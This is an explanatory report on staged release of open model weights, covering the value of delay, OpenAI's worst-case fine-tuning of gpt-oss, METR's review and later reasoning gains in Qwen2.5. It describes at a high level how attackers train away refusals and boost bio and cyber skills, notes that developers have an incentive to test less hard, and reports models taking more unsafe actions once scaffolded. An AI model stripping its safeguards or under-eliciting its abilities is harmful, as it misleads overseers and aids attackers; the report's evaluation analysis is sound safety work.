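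Verified downloads are riskier than they sound because a single leak is enough to make the model public. If 200 institutions each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Sandboxes avoid this problem and look like the better choice for the most dangerous models, although researchers can run only the experiments that the host's system supports. The report also discusses whether some future models will be too capable for any safe open tier. It suggests that better tracing of copies might eventually allow more openness, though tracing would mostly help identify who leaked a model after the damage had begun.

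Governments could add a stage of their own, but the US government's voluntary review, which gives it up to 30 days to examine a model before release, for now covers only closed models, which developers could still withdraw later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing people briefed at White House meetings, that the review framework defines a covered model as closed-source and explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. A White House official then told WIRED that the government expected to add open models in the coming months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a Chinese account of the story (凤凰网科技, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入*, 2026). The framework was still secret in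 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and there was no public sign of the extension by early December.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices decades before AI developers had to decide whether to publish model weights. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when people may later learn more about what it is worth intact. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) reached a closely related result. If better information is coming, a decision-maker who considers only the average outcome expected today will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, because waiting lets them act on the new information.

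For example, suppose that publishing a model's weights brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case public weights will also cause harm of 150 in the second period. The developer could instead host the model for the first period, which brings a benefit of 4, and then either publish the weights or shut the model down.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
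|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) | 5 |
| Host first, learn the truth, and publish only if the model is safe | 4 + (90% × 10) | 13 |
| Host first but learn nothing | 4 + 0 | 4 |
| Publish now, if the developer could recall the weights on learning the truth | 10 + (90% × 10) | 19 |

In the third row the developer shuts the model down, because publishing it in the second period would bring a gain of 10 and an average loss of 15. A developer who ignores what hosting could teach them will therefore value hosting first at 4 and publishing immediately at 5, and so will publish immediately. Henry described this mistake. Learning the truth raises the value of hosting first from 4 to 13, a kind of gain that Arrow and Fisher call quasi-option value.

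The last row shows that irreversibility lowers the expected value of the developer's best choice from 19 to 13. If weights could be recalled, the developer would publish at once and correct any mistake later. Because they can't be, it should be more patient with weights than with a hosted product, even for the same model.

Real developers can usually keep hosting. If a second period of hosting were worth another 4, hosting would be worth 8 in total even if nobody learned anything, which is already better than publishing now. Waiting can also help by giving other people time to prepare. Suppose nobody finds out whether the model is dangerous, but defenders fix enough systems during the first period to cut the possible harm from 150 to 50. Publishing in the second period is then worth 5, so hosting first and publishing later is worth 9. GPT-2's history supports this benefit less than any other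 part of the Thinking Machines proposal, because after nine months OpenAI still had no detector it considered accurate enough to rely on.

### What delay costs

Waiting scores higher in the calculation above because a 10% chance of serious harm is high. If the chance were 1% and everything else stayed the same, publishing now would be worth 18.5 and hosting first only 13.9. Waiting is better only when the chance is above about 4%. Most open models are probably well below that, so a framework that put every model through five stages would do more harm than good. Stages make sense for a model that comes close to a threshold in testing or has a new kind of ability that the tests do not cover well.

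Delay harms users, particularly those who cannot send private data to a hosted service, and it also harms defenders. OpenAI said it published the largest version of GPT-2 partly to improve detection of the model's output, having found that detectors are more reliable when trained on larger models' output. Giving vetted defenders early access reduces the harm to them, but unevenly. A large software company will get access, but a small hospital or a researcher in a country where the developer has never worked probably will not.

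A developer can sometimes help defenders more easily by sharing a model's outputs instead of its weights. In May 2019, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four GPT-2 models, including the two it was still withholding, which let researchers begin work on detecting generated text. A developer worried about cyberattacks could similarly use its own model to find vulnerabilities and report them to the people who can fix them.

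Competition limits how long a developer can usefully wait. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. If a developer of leading open models waited nine months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, a rival would quite possibly have published a similar model by then, and the delay would have achieved little beyond some extra preparation. Thinking Machines recognises this problem and wants stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. That leaves little time for slow research, which is another reason to choose the research questions and stop conditions in advance.

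Even a 30-day review may seem long to a company racing its competitors. The officials who considered adding open models to the US review worried that mandatory testing of that length could hold back AI development, 凤凰网科技 reports. They also worried that customers might distrust open models if only closed ones could get official approval. A short review could therefore help developers of open models by making customers more willing to trust them, even though it would delay their releases.

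### What hosted use reveals about modified weights

The value of 13 in the example depends on the very generous assumption that hosting reveals the truth. While a model is hosted, its developer can see what people ask it to do and which tricks get past its filters, but learns little about a version that somebody has retrained or connected to better tools.

Someone planning a serious attack also has a good reason to avoid a server where the developer keeps records, especially if the developer has announced that the weights will follow in a few months. Seeing no abuse during hosting is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that a dangerous model would lead to visible abuse during hosting only 20% of the time, and that a safe one never would. If the developer sees no abuse, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 8%, and publishing it would still do more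 harm than good on average. In this example, hosting first would be better than publishing now only if it exposed a dangerous model at least 43% of the time.

Hosted fine-tuning is closer to what happens after publication, because customers can change the model's behaviour. The provider can see which changes they try and how well those work. But Thinking Machines would keep guardrails on the service, and vetted defenders don't want to build weapons. The company can therefore learn how adaptable the model is and still not know what a determined attacker could do with it.

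A similar objection to government review is that if anyone can remove a model's safeguards, the reviewers will have tested a different model from the one that criminals use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair defence of having safeguards, but testing a model with them still does not show how it behaves without them. Reviewers can better address the objection by removing the safeguards themselves before they test.

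GPT-2's staged release produced its best evidence about modified weights at the research stage. OpenAI watched for misuse for nine months and found some talk of spam. Middlebury researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on extremist writing and showed that extremists could adapt it the same way. A developer that plans to publish weights should require a similar experiment before the last stage, whatever the earlier stages have shown about ordinary users.

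## Testing the worst version an attacker could make: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before releasing them, it trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, and measured what those copies could do. With GPT-2, outside researchers had modified the model only after its staged release began. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's form of worst-case fine-tuning, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning.

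### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After adversarial training, it beat human experts' score of about 20%.

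An attacker can train away a model's refusals, and an ambitious one can also train it to be better at a dangerous subject. A company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary biology or security work may improve the same skills by accident.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences against harmful fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who controls the data, the objective and the length of training, and who wants a model that obeys harmful requests and is still generally capable. A model that complies but writes incoherently would be useless to this attacker, so a realistic test has to measure both refusals and capability. OpenAI measured both and found that it could bring refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while keeping the model's scores on general science questions.

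### The attacker and the domains

OpenAI simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $4 million, which is within the attacker's budget. The attacker would still need the data, the expertise and enough money for failed attempts.

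Few people who might misuse a model have such resources, but a developer should still plan for the ones who do. Tse and colleagues divide potential users of frontier open weights into four groups:

- ordinary users who depend on ready-made tools
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can retrain a whole model
- organisations with resources comparable to the developer's

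OpenAI's simulated attacker seems to fall between the last two groups, so the test also covers much of what less skilled people might later download from those groups.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three categories of severe risk at the time: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Biology was the most pressing. OpenAI had just begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as "High" in that category, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help.

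OpenAI ran no adversarial training for self-improvement. To reach "High" in that category, a model would have to help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from this level. They also expected little benefit from further fine-tuning, because its original training already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI ran its usual self-improvement tests, and its hosted models o3 and o4-mini scored higher than gpt-oss.

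### How OpenAI trained the dangerous versions

Both experiments relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI started from a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it with the same system it uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a helpful-only model that it tested alongside the more specialised versions. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web while working on specialist questions, because browsing had helped earlier models on similar tests. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI created extra training material for that skill. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the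 data.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. The model had standard security tools and a web browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use in the final test.

OpenAI has published only the outline of these methods and has not released the modified models.

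### The results

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own o3, which it had rated below "High". It used a helpful-only version of o3 for these tests, to approximate what someone might get from a hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. For cybersecurity, o3 was the only outside comparison.

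| Test | Expert score | Adversarially trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% for the experts' consensus, 63% for a top-fifth expert | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
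| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a top-fifth expert | Below | Below | Significantly above |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Unknown | Three points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | Unknown | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

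Some of these comparisons are uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the release version and puts o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test as well. The paper also describes the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the model card describes it as the experts' consensus score. Under either definition, the model scored below 54%, and it also scored below the median expert's 42%.

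SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the adversarially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual probing, SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI did not adversarially train the other open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. If DeepSeek R1 without such training matches an adversarially trained gpt-oss, R1 could well be the more dangerous starting point.

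The cyber training achieved little. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after learning to browse, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as waiting on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI also tried training it on successful solutions from a stronger model and having it choose between several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

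An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

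### The release decision

OpenAI used the experiments to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" in either domain. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach it, "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". If it had, OpenAI probably could not have published the weights, because it would have needed safeguards that still worked once other people held them.

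The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests. The model card attributes this finding to OpenAI rather than to the Safety Advisory Group.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI originally compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the adversarially trained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with it. If OpenAI had finished slightly earlier, the same model might have looked like more of an advance, because marginal risk generally depends on which other models are already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a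 series of small steps could take open models to "High" without any single release standing out.

The first answer depends less on what competitors do, but the trained model may have been only slightly below the "High" level. OpenAI argued that it was generally weaker than o3, which was below "High". But o3 was close to that level, and the trained model roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests. Some results had confidence intervals several points wide. OpenAI's framework does not set a stricter limit for open weights, so a narrow pass was enough.

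The experiments were only part of OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss. The original version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, says instead that the results led the team to believe the release would do limited new harm.

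### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them. METR made 17 recommendations and published its own account in October 2025.

METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the experiments were run on gpt-oss, so the test transcripts it saw came from a modified version of o4-mini. It also saw an early draft of the paper and a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and its reviewers had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR later checked the published paper to see what had changed.

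METR marked six recommendations as highly urgent.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the test on published lab procedures was sound | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested every model |
| Train the model on material more like that test | Added lab procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing during the test | Published the results for one evaluation, by METR's count |
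| State the attacker's assumed budget, skills and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model "High", and justify them | Explained why it used the test on published procedures but did not publish criteria |

METR considers the first five implemented and the last partly addressed. Of all 17, it counts eight as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The first fix was valuable because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published procedures. A model's score on that test could therefore decide whether it counted as "High".

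OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. One was to stop using the same lab-procedure test in its thresholds, because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same information. That seems right, since an imperfect test of a skill that may hold attackers back is better than none. OpenAI also declined to rerun all its evaluations with a method that generates several answers and picks the best, because it expected little improvement. Even if that expectation was reasonable, the decision is harder to defend because the study was meant to find the most a model can do.

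The main disagreement was about the criteria for "High". METR raised it again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had set "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the process for setting them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss fell short of certain expert scores, but cannot check whether that is why it was rated below "High". METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

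METR did not assess gpt-oss's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked METR whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, but not whether they were right. The review also left out actors with more resources than OpenAI's simulated attacker, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the new weights, an example METR gives. That is a serious omission for an open release, because an attacker could build on the start-up's legitimate work for free.

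METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit at OpenAI's request. When discussing the criteria for "High", METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, and it removed the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether or how OpenAI's position on the main disputed point changed.

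### What a pass can establish

Apart from measurement error, a tester's best score cannot be higher than the best score anyone could get from the model's weights with today's methods. If the tester's score is above a threshold, the developer knows that the model can cross it. If the score is below the threshold, someone else may still be able to cross it with today's methods, and later methods may cross it even if today's cannot. OpenAI's model card accordingly describes its hacking results as likely "lower bounds on model capability".

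Fine-tuning usually gives a better estimate of a model's maximum capability than prompting does, but it doesn't show that nobody can get more out of the model. Tse and colleagues' statement that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing is therefore misleading if a developer takes it literally.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their estimate might be too low. The training sets were small and incomplete, and the hacking set contained no real examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities. They used fairly simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by having a model delegate parts of a task to helper models. They also did not try to teach the model the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

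Wallace and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on that last point. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but not in o4-mini's. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. They infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing biology text. But the two models differ in other ways, and training on less biology is different from training on none of its most dangerous parts. An attacker who adds the filtered material could still do better than OpenAI did.

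A pass is still much more informative than a lack of abuse on a hosted service. In the earlier example, the lack of abuse reduced the chance that a model was dangerous only from 10% to about 8%. If a fine-tuning test would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time, a pass would reduce that chance from 10% to about 2%. But nobody knows the real detection rate. A developer could get some idea of it by giving a second team the same weights and budget and seeing whether that team gets a much higher score.

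The detection rate depends heavily on who runs the test. OpenAI has some of the best training systems in the world and had more relevant data than most attackers could collect, so its failure to reach "High" is fairly reassuring. The same result from a small company with little experience of reinforcement learning would be much weaker evidence. Developers also have an incentive to try less hard, because less effort produces a lower score, which makes it easier to publish.

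A framework can reduce the problem by requiring a minimum effort in testing. The developer would state its budget and methods in advance and report how the score changed during training, since a score still rising at the end suggests the developer stopped too soon. An outside team could continue the work if the developer's attempt looked weak. The framework could also require a larger safety margin when the test was less thorough.

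The tests also have to measure the danger that the threshold describes. OpenAI defines "High" in biology by how much a model helps a novice, but its tests compare the model's answers with those of experts. A model might fail to find subtle errors in a procedure and still help a beginner with many easier steps. It might also answer written questions well without helping anyone complete the physical work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and that scores leave out differences between models such as how easy they are to run. Solving this would take a study of what people manage to do with the model's help, rather than more fine-tuning.

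A pass in one subject also does not carry over to another. OpenAI's category covers biological and chemical risk, and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion refers to both, but every capability test the model card reports in that category concerns biology. The evidence on chemical weapons is therefore weaker than the category's name implies. The hacking results give some support to OpenAI's decision to leave out self-improvement, because they show that a modest amount of extra training did little for the model's general ability to complete long tasks. But this is an inference from another domain, and OpenAI could have checked it directly.

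Other kinds of model need different tests. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models that work with biological data, including viral sequences, and assumes that attackers may fine-tune them or extract information from their internal workings. Written questions would miss most of what these models can do.

### Who has adopted the method

Thinking Machines has since run a fine-tuning study on Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. It credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety. Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no new uplift, and the modified models remained comparable to existing open models.

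The company calls this a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but the procedure it describes is narrower than OpenAI's. It removed the models' refusals and does not mention training them to be better at dangerous subjects. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, so testing a helpful-only model, one with its refusals removed, would capture much of the increase but miss the gains from training it to search better. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals would have revealed nothing more. Testing a helpful-only model is a sensible minimum for any open release, but it does not measure the worst an attacker could do with further training.

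Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also gives outsiders less to check than OpenAI did. It includes the overall conclusion but no scores for the modified versions. OpenAI kept its thresholds private but published charts comparing its modified models with others.

Inkling also differs from gpt-oss in ways that affect the test. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would be less useful in a laboratory because it handles only text. Inkling accepts images and audio, so its developer needs to test whether the modified model can help with what a person sees at the bench. But Inkling is more expensive to misuse. It has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, while gpt-oss-120b can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Fewer people can run or retrain Inkling, though a well-funded group still could.

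In April 2026, Meta committed to training a model in the dangerous subject before an open release, which is closer to OpenAI's method, at least as written. Tse and colleagues go further and call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They want developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to grow with the model's size. Before release, developers would also test attacks other than fine-tuning, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another. They would repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model, its tools or the form of release.

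If a developer publishes a list of the attacks it tried, with the budget and scores for each, other researchers can look for gaps in the testing. They will help most if they see the list before the weights are public.

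## How much published weights can gain later: Qwen2.5 and reasoning training

In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5, a family of language models. By the end of January 2025, two research groups had retrained the 32-billion-parameter version to reason at length before answering. On a hard mathematics contest, one group's model scored twice as high as the version Alibaba released, and the other's nearly three times as high. Both groups needed only the published weights to start, and Alibaba could not have stopped them. Even a thorough worst-case test, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, measures only what current methods can get out of a model. Qwen2.5 gives some idea of how much later methods can add, and therefore how large a safety margin should be.

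### Two ways of retraining the same model

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest method of reasoning training that would work. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They chose 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and trained Qwen2.5 to imitate Gemini's responses to them. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $14, excluding staff time, the queries to Gemini and any failed attempts.

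They also used a technique called budget forcing, which needs no training. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" instead of letting it stop. The model then continues and often corrects a mistake. This raised the contest score from 50.0 to 56.7, though the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions.

DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, used far more data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it prepared about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model, R1, and trained several smaller open models on them, a method called distillation. DeepSeek gives no separate cost for this training, but Muennighoff and colleagues needed 394 chip-hours to train on all 59,000 of their examples. If chip-hours rise in proportion to the number of examples, 800,000 would take about 5,300 chip-hours, or roughly $11,000. Turning DeepSeek's existing base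 model into R1 cost $294,000, but DeepSeek published R1's weights, so others can generate training examples with it without paying to create R1 again.

For comparison, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers for more than 10,000 steps without using any of R1's outputs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Added training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
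|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction-following release | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | More than 10,000 steps, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | 800,000 examples, mostly from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The scores are percentages. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

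The rows are not perfectly comparable. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. Muennighoff and colleagues normally scored a single attempt at each problem, while DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts. DeepSeek also started from the base version of Qwen2.5, before Alibaba had trained it to follow instructions, so 26.7 is an approximate "before" score for DeepSeek's models. These differences probably matter little compared with gains of 30 and 46 points.

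The gains on GPQA were much smaller, at 11 and 13 points. GPQA is the closest of the three to the subjects that safety frameworks cover, and longer reasoning may help less when a question depends on specialist knowledge. On MATH-500, the model's error rate fell by more than half, from 16% to 7% or less. The gains in points were small because the model had little room to improve.

### Why a test at release would have missed the gain

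Alibaba could not have used either group's training data in September 2024, because neither Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking nor R1 was available yet. OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the new reasoning models, that month but kept the method secret.

More intensive testing with familiar methods would not have revealed the gain either. When Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5 answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still did not match the retrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose AIME score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 with 64 attempts. A tester who saw the scores level off could reasonably have concluded that the model was near its limit.

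Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen2.5 had already learned to reason from its original training text and that their examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts this more firmly, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights". Good evidence supports at least part of this view. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of their answers correct. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also produced a large gain without a teacher.

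Qwen2.5 might instead have picked up the habit from examples of o1's reasoning in its training data. DeepSeek checked by repeating the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version.

But distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points, so a good teacher seems to add something too. A developer with better methods, perhaps including OpenAI in September 2024, could have found the latent ability by testing before release, but nobody could have measured what a teacher that did not yet exist would add. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how Muennighoff and colleagues soon trained an improved version, s1.1, by replacing Gemini's examples with R1's. Open models usually trail the best hosted ones by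 some months, so people who want to improve published weights will often have a stronger model to use as a teacher.

### Estimates of later gains

Researchers had warned about such gains before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to work step by step, or having it choose among many answers. They compared these techniques by asking how much more computing a developer would need to get the same improvement by training a larger model:

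compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Here *C* is the computing used to train the original model, and *C′* is the computing needed to train an equally good model without the technique. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that took about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26.

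Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because they come from the papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose tests that showed good results. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, but had too little data to say how quickly they set in.

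More recent studies of fixed models also report large gains, but some mostly reflect a poor initial test. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office tasks in simulated workplaces. Without added instructions and scaffolding, none completed more than 8% of the tasks. With them, the best five completed between 53% and 63%, including GLM-5, an open-weight model, at 60%. The study calls the low scores an "information floor, not a capability floor", because the models lacked basic information about the workplace, and many runs ended within three steps. A competent tester would have supplied that information before release. The added help also led the models to take unsafe actions more often, and GLM-5's rate rose from at most 4% to 23%.

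*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports an even larger jump from a small change. It tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. Forcing the model to answer when it reached the limit, with no retraining, added 56.2 points on GPQA, 14.5 on a coding test and 8.9 on AIME. Much of the gain seems to come from questions on which the model had run out of tokens before answering. The result is therefore better evidence that tests with low token limits underestimate models than that old weights keep getting better. Meta's April 2026 framework reduces the risk of such underestimates fairly well, since Meta promises to test with a scaffold suited to the task and enough tokens to reach the model's maximum or the point where scores stop rising.

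There is less evidence from dangerous-capability tests. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight H100 chip-hours, worth about $16, to improve an AI agent that attempts hacking challenges. The agent's performance rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level, which would take a score of 50 to above 70. OpenAI's hacking training for gpt-oss produced a far smaller gain despite a much larger assumed budget, so a developer cannot rely on a gain measured on one model or test to predict the gain on another.

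Improvements from scaffolding alone may run out. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, proposes as a hypothesis to test that a fixed model's success rises more and more slowly as its scaffold becomes more complex. One deliberately minimal scaffold already solves about 74% of a standard set of software problems. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) predicts an exception for agents that write new tools while they work and keep them for later rounds. Even if the returns from one method flatten, Qwen2.5 shows that a new method can bring further gains.

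### A release rule that allows for later gains

A developer can allow for these gains with a simple rule, publishing a model's weights only if

worst measured score + expected later gain < release threshold

The worst measured score is the highest score the developer obtained through worst-case fine-tuning, with good tools. Suppose it is 60 and the threshold is 75.

| Expected later gain | Projected score | Decision | Highest measured score that would pass |
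|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | Publish | Just under 65 |
| 20 | 80 | Do not publish | Just under 55 |

The test result is the same in both rows, so the decision depends entirely on the forecast. A framework that specifies the threshold in detail but leaves the forecast to the developer's judgement does not specify the most important number.

An average forecast is also too lenient if the developer is unsure how much the model will gain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the gain will be 10 and a 30% chance that it will be 20. The average is 13, so the projected score is 73 and the rule allows publication. But the model still has a 30% chance of reaching 80 after the developer has lost control of it. A developer that cannot recall the weights should use a high estimate, such as one with only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Here that estimate would be 20, and the developer would not publish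 the weights.

Qwen2.5 shows that a guessed allowance for later gains can be too small. If AIME had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 50, the model would have passed with its score of 26.7 plus an allowance of 20 points. The s1 recipe would have taken it over the threshold about four months later. On GPQA, the same allowance would have covered both groups' gains. A developer therefore needs a separate allowance for each kind of test.

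The gains of 30 and 46 points on AIME probably overstate the allowance needed, though. They are measured from the version Alibaba released, and a tester in 2024 could have raised that version's score somewhat by fine-tuning it on mathematics. The allowance should cover only what later methods add to the tester's best result, since that result would already include the gain from fine-tuning.

The best way for a developer to estimate the allowance is probably to apply today's best methods to several sets of weights published one or two years earlier, then compare the results with the highest scores testers obtained when those models were new. The developer should use the same kinds of dangerous-capability tests that it uses for release decisions, because gains on mathematics tests may be a poor predictor of gains in laboratory work.

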